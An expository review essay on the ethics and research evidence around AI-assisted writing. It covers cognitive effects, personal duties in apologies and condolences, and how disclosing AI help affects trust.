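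Her two remarks are compatible. Fear of choosing the wrong words takes up attention, so a volunteer relieved of it could think more about the person who posted. The same tool could also let a volunteer reply without reading the post properly. Kim and colleagues did not measure how closely anyone read, and 15 interviews cannot show which effect is more common. Eight of the 15 people interviewed usually only observed, and said discomfort with writing kept them from replying. Without help they might not reply at all, in which case they lose little by accepting it.

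### Writing as a way of thinking

Researchers rarely owe their readers affection, so they have less reason than people who send personal messages to feel guilty about machine-written prose. But they may lose a way of thinking through their ideas. Many teachers and scholars say that people develop ideas by writing, rather than merely recording ideas they already had. The historian Steven Mintz says that writing "forces us to reflect, think, analyze and reason".

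Suppose a biologist is writing that a drug slowed a tumour's growth because it blocked an enzyme. When she reaches the word "because", she may realise that her experiment showed only that both things happened. If a program drafts the sentence, the "because" may already be there, smoothly phrased, and she has to catch the mistake as a reader. Discussion sections consist largely of such sentences, and they are also where Holzwarth and colleagues found the most signs of LLM help.

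This kind of loss may not show in the text. Hwang and colleagues interviewed 19 professional writers, who mostly tied authenticity to the experience of writing. When the researchers showed work to 30 keen readers, the readers could not tell AI-assisted pieces from unassisted ones and were less concerned than the writers about the use of AI.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, is the best-known evidence that people think less when a machine writes for them. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions, 18 with an LLM, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no help. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). In a fourth session, 18 of the participants returned. Those who had used the LLM now wrote without it, and those who had written unaided now used it.

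The LLM group had the weakest connectivity, meaning signals from different parts of the scalp were the least closely linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. Those who gave up the LLM in the fourth session did not fully catch up. Kosmyna and colleagues coined the term "cognitive debt" for this reduced engagement, according to *PAUSE* (2026).

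Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their *Comment on* that paper, argue that it claims too much. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. Kosmyna's group ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses on pairs of electrodes without explaining how they had chosen them or making clear how they had corrected for chance results. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, 1,000 tests of nonexistent effects would produce about 50 "significant" results.

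The EEG results are also hard to interpret. The study counted a connection as "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections did not necessarily have less active brains. In some frequency bands, the LLM group had stronger connectivity than the search-engine group. Lower connectivity could also come from shifts in attention or weaker motivation, neither of which implies lasting harm.

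The trouble people had quoting their essays is easier to accept, but it shows less. The search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the unaided group, so relying on a tool did not by itself impair memory. Perhaps people remember sentences better when they wrote them. Stanković and colleagues make a similar point about ownership, that people who said their essays were not fully theirs may have been accurately describing who wrote them. They also object that someone can understand an argument without being able to quote it.

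The fourth session doesn't settle whether it is better to write alone first and bring in the LLM later, because Kosmyna and colleagues contradict themselves. In the results, they report that people who switched from the LLM to writing alone quoted more accurately than people who switched the other way, but in the discussion they report the opposite. The session also reused earlier essay prompts, so practice may have affected the results.

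In other studies, too, people reported making less mental effort with an LLM. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned students to write an argument with or without ChatGPT, and those with ChatGPT reported less effort, attention and deep thought. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a survey of office and other knowledge workers in which frequent users reported less mental effort and a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". Both findings rely on self-reports. We would also expect any useful tool to reduce effort, so the reduction is a loss only if the effort was doing the writer some good.

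Firmer evidence of lost learning comes from tasks other than writing. *PAUSE* cites a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that a chatbot can solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of retention. Solving exercises differs from writing an essay, but the result supports the worry that students learn less when they skip the practice.

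None of these studies examined scientists writing up their own results. A scientist has usually spent months on a problem and answered colleagues' questions about it before writing, so she probably loses less than a student whose only serious contact with a subject is the essay. Doctoral students fall between the two, since many learn to interpret results partly by drafting papers and having a supervisor criticise them.

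### A duty to one's own mind

Aylsworth and Castro (2024), in *Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?*, argue that students have a moral duty to write their own humanities papers, whatever their teachers allow. They use "humanities papers" to mean papers in which a student gives or weighs reasons for a disputable conclusion, such as that eating meat is wrong. They don't base this duty on the risk of invented references or poor prose, since better chatbots could remove both.

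Aylsworth and Castro first reject three more familiar reasons for students to do their own writing. Using a chatbot may be cheating, but only while the teacher forbids it, and some teachers now encourage it. Students may lose an ability, but people have lost many abilities without much harm. London taxi drivers memorise 25,000 streets, while other drivers manage well with satellite navigation. The third reason, that writing is thinking, is not enough either, because counting the blades of grass in a garden also takes concentration and nobody has a duty to do it.

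They consider the slogan about thinking incomplete because it does not explain why this kind of thinking matters. A full explanation would have to name something valuable for its own sake, show that everyone has reason to value it, and connect it closely enough to writing. A weak connection would prove little, just as the few nutrients in a car are no reason to eat one.

In "Should I Use ChatGPT to Write My Papers?", Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro argue that a student who hands a humanities paper to a chatbot neglects a duty to themselves, even if no teacher or classmate suffers. The duty is to respect what Immanuel Kant called humanity, a person's capacity to set and pursue their own ends. Following Kant, they argue that everybody must value this capacity. Someone who denies that it matters will presumably give reasons, and in weighing those reasons they use that capacity and so endorse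 it. Writing a humanities paper trains the capacity because the student has to decide what to believe and why.

Using a capacity may not commit someone to valuing it. People can argue in English that English has no special value without contradicting themselves, and a sceptic could say the same about reasoning. But the conclusion doesn't need such a strong argument, because most people already believe that being able to decide for oneself how to live is important and that education should develop this ability.

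A larger difficulty is how much the duty requires. Kant thought that people must develop their abilities but left them considerable freedom over how and when. So a student who uses a chatbot for one paper in a bad week has not clearly done wrong, though one who does so for every paper probably has. Aylsworth and Castro also accept that oral exams, discussions or presentations could serve the same purpose as essays, and that the duty depends on teachers setting worthwhile assignments. They are therefore defending a kind of mental exercise, and essays are one convenient way to do it.

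Aylsworth and Castro don't limit their argument to undergraduates. A scientist's discussion section resembles a humanities paper far more than a methods section with its doses and instrument settings does, because it gives reasons for a conclusion that others may dispute. An experienced scientist can already weigh such reasons, but Aylsworth and Castro speak of a duty to "foster and safeguard" that capacity, and someone who stopped weighing reasons altogether might eventually lose it.

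### Dictation, editing and co-authors

One reply is that people have long had help with their writing. John Milton dictated *Paradise Lost*, editors rewrite authors' sentences, and most scientific papers have several authors, some of whom may not have drafted a paragraph. If these authors lost nothing important, perhaps chatbot users don't either.

Aylsworth and Castro define writing as having the ideas and expressing them in one's own words, so Milton wrote the poem he dictated, and the people who took it down did not. They imagine a student, Ray, who copies out a paper on John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* as his classmate Rosa dictates it. Ray has put every word on the page, but he cannot explain any of it to his professor. Someone who signs a chatbot's essay is in the same position as Ray.

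Editing is a harder case, because it includes everything from correcting a comma to rebuilding an argument. Aylsworth and Castro allow spellcheckers, but think students should generally not use chatbots even to brainstorm, outline or rephrase awkward sentences. That seems too strict, since a student who talks over an outline with a classmate gets much the same help, and few teachers would object. The participants in Kim's study accepted a good deal of revision as long as they had decided what to say, which is a more plausible place to draw the line.

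For researchers, the strongest precedent for handing over writing is co-authorship. In an example from Hurshman and colleagues, a senior professor, Smith, supplied a thesis, let a postdoc write the draft and then criticised it. Smith missed whatever the drafting would have taught, as did Jones, who used an LLM. But Smith's postdoc presumably learned where the argument was weak by trying to write it, whereas nobody did in Jones's case. A laboratory that replaces its junior authors with a program might produce equally good papers for some years while training fewer people who can write the next ones.

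Shared writing has sometimes made people uneasy. According to Fortune (2026), a 1953 article noted that scholars of the time could use "ghostwriting" and "forgery" interchangeably. When the actress Millie Bobby Brown published a novel in 2023 that she had written with a ghostwriter, one critic on social media told her she should be ashamed. The precedents show that people have long divided up the work of writing, but not that they thought they lost nothing by it.

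Jones still thinks when checking a draft critically, but this is a different kind of work from writing one. Bui and colleagues cite research in which AI suggestions moved writers from producing ideas towards judging the ones they were offered. A scientist who checks a machine-written discussion section can reject a bad explanation of her results, but she may be less likely to think of a better one that the program left out. This is a reasonable guess about scientific writing, and testing it would require comparing the ideas in assisted and unassisted drafts by the same researchers.

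A biologist who writes her whole paper in Portuguese and has a program translate it into English loses almost none of the thinking that writing requires, because she has already worked through each step of her argument in the language she thinks in. She misses some practice in English, and she has to check that the translation kept her meaning. Struggling with English articles and prepositions would probably have taught her little about biology.

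## Is it wrong to send someone words that a machine composed?

A machine-written apology may hurt the recipient and make the sender feel guilty, but neither feeling proves that the sender did wrong. The philosopher Davide Battisti (2025), in *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, argues that some senders do wrong, using the example of an invented couple, Jamie and Kia, who have quarrelled by text message. Jamie pastes the messages into ChatGPT, looks over its replies and sends them to Kia. The replies are better than anything Jamie could have written, and they say exactly what Jamie means. They persuade Kia, and the quarrel ends.

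The messages are sincere and the outcome is good, so any wrong must lie in how the messages were written. Similar things happen in real life. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) analyses 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication, including an essay by Stephen Anderson, who had ChatGPT draft an apology to his wife and then a "heartfelt reply" to her text.

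### Concealment, effort and commitment

Battisti accepts that hiding the use of AI may be part of what Jamie did wrong, but points out that Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie had told her. Similarly, a student who hides a cheat sheet in an exam does wrong mainly by gaining an unfair advantage and keeping the teacher from finding out what the student knows, rather than by hiding the sheet. The experiments on love letters and apologies support the prediction about Kia, because participants rated people lower even for open and limited use of AI. Hass's experiments on guilt suggest that deception matters more to senders.

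Another complaint is that Jamie was lazy. Robbins and Blundell (2025) observe in *Losing Our Voice?* that an apology in passing is worth less than a handwritten card with flowers, partly because the card takes more work. But Battisti sees no reason to blame people who are naturally good at making up after a quarrel and hardly have to try. Jamie may also have worked quite hard at prompting and checking. Someone who makes less effort can deserve less praise without deserving blame. Robbins and Blundell think some reductions in effort are morally wrong, but admit that they may not be able to say which.

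Perhaps effort matters because it shows commitment, and sometimes a partner who won't spend an hour on a quarrel doesn't care much about the relationship. But Jamie may have used ChatGPT for fear of putting things badly, which would show more concern for Kia than avoiding every argument would. Kelly, the interviewee whose mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her, saw it this way.

Battisti considers these explanations one at a time and finds that none accounts for the whole wrong, but together they might. If Jamie had told Kia about ChatGPT, spent an evening on the messages and plainly cared about the relationship, all three complaints would be answered, and it would be much less clear that Jamie did anything wrong. In discussing effort, Battisti allows that good intentions and full disclosure "could make Jamie's behavior, all things considered, appropriate". He needs a further argument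 to show that something would still be missing.

### Duties that a person must perform personally

That argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of duty. An outcome-based obligation is a duty to get something done. If one partner has agreed to mow the lawn but does it slowly and leaves ugly marks, paying a gardener fulfils the duty and probably pleases the other partner more. An authenticity-based obligation is fulfilled only if the person who owes it performs it personally. In Battisti's example, a woman's sister has died, and her partner, who is bad at comforting people, could pay a psychologist to console her. The psychologist might well do it better, but she wants comfort from her partner.

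Couples differ over which duties are personal. Helping a partner study for an exam may be a chore in one relationship and deeply personal in another, depending on what the two can reasonably expect of each other. Battisti thinks many people would count consoling, settling a quarrel and asking for forgiveness as personal duties. Robbins and Blundell give the example of someone who tries to delegate such a duty by sending their mother to apologise to their partner, because she is better at apologies.

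In such cases, according to Battisti, a partner can demand second-person authenticity. Philosophers usually discuss authenticity as being true to oneself, whether that means discovering who one really is or, as Jean-Paul Sartre thought, creating it. That idea is little help to Kia, who cannot look inside Jamie to find a true self and so has no grounds for complaint. She can judge second-person authenticity from what Jamie does. It has two conditions:

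- **Authorship.** The person performs the action, which includes going through the thinking and feeling that bring it about.
- **Consistency.** The action fits the person's practical identity, meaning the patterns of thinking, behaving and reacting that the partner has come to know.

When a usually sober man gets drunk and makes inappropriate jokes, the jokes are his own, but he is not behaving like the person his partner knows. The consistency condition still allows people to change. Battisti describes Anthony, a shy man who takes acting classes and gradually becomes more outgoing. His partner Tamara can revise her picture of him as he changes. Anthony also does not have to live up to a romantic idea of him that his behaviour never supported.

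Jamie's messages fail the consistency condition because Jamie could not have written them and might not even fully understand them. Better technology could remove this problem if Jamie uploaded all their past conversations so that ChatGPT could imitate how Jamie writes to Kia. This is realistic, since a group of researchers has already tuned a model on the published work of three of its members, and it seemed to pick up their style and reasoning. The new messages would sound like Jamie, but Jamie still would not have thought about how to structure the apology, what to tell Kia or which ideas to include. Battisti therefore thinks they would fail the authorship condition. He adds that Kia needs to work out whether the bond between them is intact, and that messages from ChatGPT make this harder.

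Sending a message may be wrong even if the sender wrote it. Weirich imagines someone who writes a love letter and, after the relationship ends, sends the same letter to a new partner. Battisti can explain what is wrong here, because he requires the thinking and feeling to come from the relationship with the partner who receives the letter.

It is less obvious that an apology requires the person to find the words. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) uses the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest kind of apology. These include acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, naming the harm and the principle that makes it wrong, feeling sorrow or guilt, and undertaking not to do it again. Magnus and colleagues think chatbots can never really apologise for their own mistakes, but that the same sentences could be a sincere apology if a person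 used them. Smith's list doesn't require the person to have composed the text. The closest item is sincerity, which rules out merely repeating what somebody else said to say. If Jamie understands ChatGPT's messages and means them, they could have all twelve features.

Composing the apology still matters in practice, because Jamie has to work out what the harm was in order to name it. If ChatGPT worked that out from Kia's messages, Jamie may only have agreed with a plausible account, which is easy for someone who wants a quarrel to end. Kia could find out by asking Jamie in person the next day what went wrong between them. If Jamie can answer well, Kia has lost little by receiving borrowed wording. That suggests a weaker duty than Battisti's, under which Jamie only has to understand and feel what the apology expresses. Writing it unaided is the usual way to get there and gives Kia good evidence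 that Jamie did, but it may not be a duty in itself.

### Friends, printed cards and speechwriters

People often ask friends for advice about a quarrel, and hardly anyone thinks it wrong. If so, asking ChatGPT should be acceptable too, and Kia might even prefer it to having Jamie discuss her with friends. Battisti replies that it depends on what the friend does. A friend who asks questions until Jamie understands the argument takes nothing away from Jamie's apology, and neither does a chatbot that helps in the same way. A friend who dictates the reply creates the same problem as ChatGPT writing it, so Battisti thinks people should reconsider whether to tolerate such help. The main difference is that friends may be busy, bad at it or unwilling, while ChatGPT is always available and unlikely to refuse. People will therefore use it more often than friends to avoid personal duties.

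Not everyone will accept this conclusion about friends. Wang and Luppi cite the philosopher Ellie Anderson, who describes women asking friends to help them decode men's brief messages and write replies. Someone who finds this harmless can reverse the argument and conclude that ChatGPT's drafts are harmless too. Liu's experiment with the imagined friend Taylor gives Battisti some support, because participants reacted much the same to a human helper as to AI. The privacy point is also weaker than it looks. One interviewee in research that Wang and Luppi cite was reluctant to paste a partner's messages into a chatbot because "it's also their texts".

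One commenter on Reddit defended AI messages by comparing them to "picking out a nice greeting card". But nobody thinks the buyer of a card wrote the verse, and many buyers add a line of their own. In *How it feels to get an AI email from a friend*, the recipient makes a similar comparison as a complaint, likening the email to a birthday card with only the printed message inside, and to a letter the friend had told a secretary to send. A card like that is a little disappointing but hardly wrong, and the same seems true of a machine-written greeting if the sender says where it came from. It is different when the sender hides this. Wang and Luppi quote a woman who discovered that ChatGPT had written every card her husband had given her, and every apology he had made over several months. The top comment on her post said the lying would be the dealbreaker.

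Speechwriters also write under other people's names, usually without credit. But people who listen to a president generally know that someone else may have written the speech, and they mostly want to learn what the government will do. In Battisti's terms, the president's duty to them is largely outcome-based. Officials can even apologise for things they did not do, as in Robbins and Blundell's example of a German chancellor apologising to the Jewish community for Nazi crimes. Such an apology gets its weight from the office, so it loses little if an aide drafted it. A eulogy is more like Jamie's apology, because the mourners want to hear from someone who knew the dead person. A writer who spends an afternoon collecting a son's memories of his father can leave the son's thoughts intact, but has to invent them when given only a name and two dates.

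### Is the problem that the author is a machine?

The email from Vanderbilt's Peabody College about the Michigan State shooting was partly official and partly personal, since it came from an office but offered support to frightened students. Weirich argues that people are troubled mainly because the writer has no part in the relationship, rather than because the writer isn't human. If the university had paid a freelancer to express its sympathy, or a teenager had asked his mother to write his apology, the recipients could reasonably be disappointed even though a human wrote every word. She uses the term "emotional outsourcing" for avoiding an emotional task by giving it to someone or something else.

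This explains the students' reaction better than a simple dislike of machines would. A staff member who adapted an old letter would also have used a formula, but would at least have had to think about the students. Weirich regards such thinking as an act of care. She treats the fault as a matter of degree, since a machine-written message lacks some of the thought that should go into it, and she leaves open whether outsourcing is sometimes the best choice.

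Battisti is similarly cautious about relationships outside romance. He thinks people may see little wrong with postal workers using AI to serve customers better. Doctors are a harder case, and he suggests that using AI to explain a diagnosis may differ morally from using it to comfort a patient. In science, referees probably have the clearest obligation based on authenticity, since the editor wants their own judgement.

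Others object to the machine itself. In *Authenticity*, a lesson in their online course on language models, Bergstrom and West write, "Don't use an LLM to write a love note or a condolence letter." They see no harm in using one for a corporate memo about accounting procedure. They argue that a model cannot express a person's feelings because it does not know what that person thinks and has no thoughts of its own. They say that an LLM could perhaps help someone draft an apology, but that passing its words off as one's own would make the apology less sincere.

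A model does not know what the sender thinks, which is a good reason not to ask it for a condolence letter with a one-line request. That reason is weaker when the sender types out a page of memories of the person who died and asks for help arranging them, because the model then has the sender's own thoughts to work with. A blanket rule against using a model is easier to follow and keeps people from talking themselves into exceptions, but it also forbids some letters that their recipients would have been glad to get.

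Robbins and Blundell argue that to communicate is to convey somebody's desires, emotions or views, and that a model has none to convey. Even the mother who apologises to her child's partner may be sorry about how she brought her child up, whereas an algorithm is not sorry about anything. They think this follows from what communication is, so it would still hold for more capable models. Magnus and colleagues note that some philosophers believe models have something at least a little like beliefs.

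Who is right about that hardly matters to the quarrel between Jamie and Kia, because Jamie is not asking Kia to forgive ChatGPT. People express their feelings by choosing a card with a printed verse and signing it, even though the verse has no feelings either. So the argument shows only that a model cannot apologise on its own account, and Jamie may still be able to use its words to apologise. Robbins and Blundell themselves accept that people could transform a machine's output enough for it to count as human expression, depending on how many choices, and what kind, they left to the program.

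They also worry about what happens if everybody does this. One of the two has a partner who writes her poems, which she finds romantic and cheesy. He doesn't use AI, but if he saw other people giving their partners polished poems written with it, he might doubt his own and start using it too, and she would lose something she loves. One assisted poem does almost no damage of this kind, so the worry is a reason for general restraint but a poor reason to blame Jamie.

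### The case for permission

The strongest defence of machine help is that some people have the feeling but not the words. This was the most common justification in Wang and Luppi's collection. One person was sorry but could not say so without sounding defensive. Wang and Luppi call putting a feeling into words "articulation labour", and argue that people can hand over this work but not the feeling itself. They also cite research suggesting that boys often learn not to put feelings into words. A man who grew up like that may have to choose between a machine-assisted apology, an unaided one that makes the quarrel worse, and none at all.

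The authorship condition demands the most from people who are worst at writing. Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, therefore imagines a more careful Jamie, who keeps refining the request and edits the result. This Jamie might find words for things that were previously impossible to say. Lavazza also appeals to Immanuel Kant, who held that an action has moral worth when a person does it out of duty, whatever their inclinations. On this view, Jamie deserves credit for using ChatGPT out of a sense of duty to apologise.

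Battisti (2025), in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, replies that Kia still could not tell which parts came from Jamie, or whether the relationship could manage without outside help. He also denies that authenticity means following one's inclinations. An arrogant man who hates apologising can still apologise authentically, as long as he bears the burden himself. Finally, he draws on Kant's view that people have a duty to do only what they can. Jamie can manage a clumsy apology alone, so Battisti concludes that Jamie does not owe Kia the better one that requires ChatGPT.

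The last point does not show that sending the better apology is wrong, since people are allowed to do many things they have no duty to do. To show that it is wrong, Battisti has to assume that an apology written with ChatGPT does not fulfil the duty, which is what he and Lavazza disagree about. His objection that Kia cannot separate Jamie's contribution from ChatGPT's is stronger, but Jamie could partly meet it by showing her the drafts. Battisti also concedes that Kia might postpone her judgement until she sees whether Jamie learns to apologise better. An assisted apology could then be a reasonable first step for someone who is trying to learn.

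Using a machine to help write in a second language is easier to defend. Battisti accepts translation and thinks it may even strengthen a relationship between people who don't share a first language. He is not a native English speaker, and he declares in both papers that he used ChatGPT for help with the language but that the ideas, sentences and arguments remained his own.

Some disabilities justify more help than that. A person with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, may know what they want to say but be unable to produce the sentence. A program that offers several sentences does more than translate, but the person still chooses the one that fits what they mean. A partner who knows about the aphasia is unlikely to mistake the help for indifference. The consistency condition can allow for this too, because the partner would come to know the person as someone who uses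 such a program.

If a duty depends on what partners reasonably expect of each other, they can agree to expect something different. Wang and Luppi describe a couple who kept having the same argument about chores. They asked ChatGPT, in voice mode, to "translate" each side to the other, and the woman found that it helped because neither of them "had to be the bad guy". Expectations may also vary between cultures. Wang and Luppi think that the demand for partners to put their inner lives into words belongs to a largely English-speaking, middle-class model of intimacy. Borrowed words may offend nobody where people mostly show devotion through what they do, or use set phrases when someone dies.

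This defence works only if both people share the expectation. Jamie cannot end a duty to Kia by deciding that wording doesn't matter. Most partners also seem to think wording matters, since negative reactions to admitted use far outnumbered positive ones in the accounts Wang and Luppi found. But their search terms favoured difficult cases, so the accounts cannot show how common either reaction is.

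### When the machine does only part of the work

Nearly everyone in this debate would allow a program to correct spelling, and few would defend having it write a love letter from a one-line request. Battisti also allows people to ask ChatGPT whether a passage is unclear or open to misunderstanding, because it is then a proofreader and not an author. Wang and Luppi consider a program a tool if it only fixes spelling or suggests synonyms, but a third party to the relationship once it interprets the partner's behaviour and proposes what to say and why. They call the arrangement a covert triad if only one partner knows about it.

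These two ways of drawing the line give different answers when people use a chatbot to think. Battisti approves of talking a quarrel over with ChatGPT beforehand, provided that it helps people understand their own feelings. Yet a program can influence an apology more by explaining what the partner meant than by rewriting the sentences. Wang and Luppi mention a journalist who uploaded the whole chat history of her relationship, and the program told her that her boyfriend was the better communicator. Another person could not tell whether they were angry or hurt until they described the situation to ChatGPT and it asked them a question. The question may simply have helped, but a program's suggestion can also shape the feeling, in which case someone could write every word of a message and still get its substance from the machine.

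Proofreading can also change a message more than it seems to, if it turns into the kind of polishing that Chen and Chen tested. Someone who writes their own message but keeps asking whether it sounds too cold, and accepts each softer version, may end up with one that no longer sounds like them. A recipient in Wang and Luppi's collection noticed that the long, emotional messages had all "started to sound identical".

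The arguments apply least clearly to a machine draft that the sender then rewrites. Noessel, a married man quoted in The Press Democrat's *Need to write your vows?*, would see nothing wrong with keeping the structure of a chatbot's vows and replacing its sentences with heartfelt ones. Battisti would probably object, because he thinks people must work out the structure and ideas themselves. That seems too strict for vows, whose structure is largely conventional, but it is more convincing for an apology, where the main task is deciding what to admit.

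A condolence letter is closer to the vows, since its opening and closing are nearly always conventional. A sender could reasonably let a program write those parts and then write the middle without help, telling a story about the father that his daughter may never have heard. Copying out a program's entire draft by hand, unchanged, takes more effort and looks more personal, but it adds none of the sender's own thinking and makes the daughter less likely to guess that a program wrote it.

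## Should machine help be disclosed, and what happens to trust?

Readers may trust a text less when they learn that a machine helped write it. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) showed 547 people a short text in favour of remote work, either a work email or a social media post, from someone called JT. They told some participants that JT had written it alone, others that JT had used a tool such as ChatGPT to refine it, and the rest that the tool had written it without JT's oversight. Participants who were told that AI was involved found the text less trustworthy and less authentic, and were less willing to rely on its content. Yet participants thought it important that people disclose their use of AI. Sahebi and colleagues call this the "disclosure paradox" and fear that it gives writers a reason not to disclose.

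In that experiment the researchers, not JT, revealed the AI use. A writer who discloses it might earn enough credit for honesty to make up for the loss.

### The price of admitting it

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, tested how disclosing AI use affects trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that trust fell in every one. It fell by 16 percent among students whose professor admitted using AI for grading, by 18 percent among investors in firms whose advertisements disclosed it, and by 20 percent among graphic designers' clients. Any credit for honesty was too small to offset this disclosure penalty, the loss of trust or esteem that a writer suffers for admitting machine help.

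Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output. In EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, Schilke and Reimann add that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but frequent AI users judged disclosure as harshly as everyone else, which the researchers call a form of hypocrisy.

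In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use, for example with a detector. Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy, but that depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting AI use lowers trust by 18 points and exposure lowers it by 30. A writer who keeps quiet then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 60 percent (18 ÷ 30). The real chance is probably far lower, because most recipients of everyday messages suspect nothing and detectors often miss text that a person has reworked. Disclosure suits a lawyer whose opponents will check every line of a brief, but most writers who care only about their reputation would do better to say nothing.

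Schilke and Reimann have since studied why disclosure lowers trust. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read the managing director's letter dismissing a colleague. Half also saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in that group and 2.81 in the other, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. So small a sample gives only modest evidence, but a repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. Participants who saw the disclosure also rated the director's way of working as less typical, and the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann think that people first notice something unusual and only then question the person's dedication and sincerity. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. However, they measured these opinions without manipulating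 them, so the experiments can't establish that order.

### Where the penalty is small or absent

The penalty seems to be strongest for writing that people value as somebody's own work. *The authenticity penalty* summarises 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. People rated pieces lower when they believed AI was involved in writing them, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

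The effect of disclosure on trust almost disappears in dealings over money. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) had 1,637 people play a game in which one player decides how much money to send to another. The amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return, so sending money requires trust. Before the transfer, the second player wrote a message asking for that trust, and half could use a program that suggested how to continue. Telling the first player about the program did not measurably change the money sent or the trust that players reported. In the larger of the paper's two studies, messages written without AI brought in slightly more money, whether or not the first player knew how they were written.

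These players risked real money, whereas people in vignette experiments only give opinions. But they were also strangers who met once, and "you can trust me" is weak evidence from a stranger even without a label, so adding one could make little difference. The result fits the finding by Khadpe and colleagues that a label weakens whatever a message would otherwise have shown about its sender.

Readers who want information are also fairly tolerant. *Man vs. machine*, an experiment with research blog posts in eleven countries, found no distrust of AI-generated text when readers knew who or what had written it. In *LLM or Human?*, 69 readers with a background in machine learning or a related field rated research abstracts. Some were told how each abstract was written, and the rest had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in human-written abstracts edited by an LLM was 0.83 among readers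 who knew and 0.28 among those who guessed. The figures were 0.78 and 0.38 for abstracts written entirely by people, and 0.54 and 0.51 for those written entirely by an LLM. Readers who guessed suspected some LLM involvement in all three types. Disclosure may have raised trust in the human and edited abstracts by ending that suspicion, although the sample is small and the labels came from the researchers, not from the abstracts' authors.

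Trust also depends on how detailed the disclosure is. In the experiment on news articles in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a detailed notice about AI reduced trust, but a one-line notice did not. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version. Both notices led readers to check the sources more often, which is much of the purpose of disclosure. Lower trust is not always harmful, since readers should trust a careless article less.

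Most of this research covers only a few countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) points out that the disclosure experiments it reviews, including those of Schilke and Reimann, used American, Dutch and British samples.

### What writers owe their readers

If writers usually benefit from not disclosing AI help, the case for disclosure has to rest on what they owe other people. *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* (Sahebi and Montefiore, 2026) compares two examples. In one, a man has ChatGPT tidy his meeting notes and doesn't mention it when a colleague remarks on how clear they are. In the other, a woman gives a heartfelt eulogy for her best friend, and the friend's child later discovers that AI wrote all of it.

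Their analysis relies on the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between deceptions about the world, such as claiming to have seen a horse in the street, and deceptions about oneself, such as faking a talent or hiding one. The man may be able to write clear notes, and the woman may have loved her friend, so they aren't necessarily faking anything about themselves. But their audiences are still wrong about what happened. The colleague believes the man showed his ability by writing the notes, and the mourners believe the speech came from the woman's feelings.

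Sahebi and Montefiore regard nondisclosure as deceptive and somewhat objectionable in both cases, but permit it in the first because that case is trivial. People generally don't mention using a spellchecker either. Disclosure matters more for the eulogy because the mourners care that it comes from the friend. They conclude that people ought to disclose AI use in nontrivial cases, and that social norms determine which cases those are.

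They allow an exception for a friend so overcome by grief that she could only have a speech ready in time by using AI. But grief doesn't explain why she hid it. She could have said in one sentence that she had needed help finding the words, and the mourners would probably have understood. A better excuse for silence would be that admitting it would have hurt the family that day, though she could still have told them later.

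The case is different for research and argument, where readers need to know how far to rely on the text. The forum post *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* (Fairless, 2026) extends a custom among effective altruists, who often tell readers how long they spent on their research and how deep it went. Fairless argues that a prominent note about AI use would help readers decide how sceptical to be, because language models make convincing mistakes. The post's own opening note mentions a light copyedit with Claude and Grammarly.

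A commenter called River objected that asking writers to disclose machine help was like asking whether they had used Microsoft Word or a typewriter, since the author answers for the claims either way. Fairless agreed that nobody should have to declare a dictionary, but asked River to imagine 80 pages of calculations done on a calculator that makes random errors. The author is supposed to have checked them, but many authors have not. The thousands of invented references in the scientific literature support Fairless's point. They also suggest that a disclosure would be useful if it said that a chatbot had suggested the references, because readers would then know what to check. Learning that it had corrected the commas would give them nothing to act on.

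People may already interpret disclosure as information about whether someone checked the text. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. The student accepted machine-worded feedback if it reflected the teacher's own reading of the work, but rejected feedback that the teacher had pasted in unread. Farooq and colleagues therefore suggest that teachers say what they checked and changed instead of only labelling feedback as machine-written. Nobody has tested this approach on students, and Schilke and Reimann's participants lost trust even when told that a person had reviewed the output.

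### Reasons to leave it to the writer

Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), some of whom used to support compulsory disclosure in science, now argue against it in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*. Their argument covers only help with the grammar, style and readability of text that the author has already written. They treat text that a program generates from scratch differently, because it obscures where the ideas came from.

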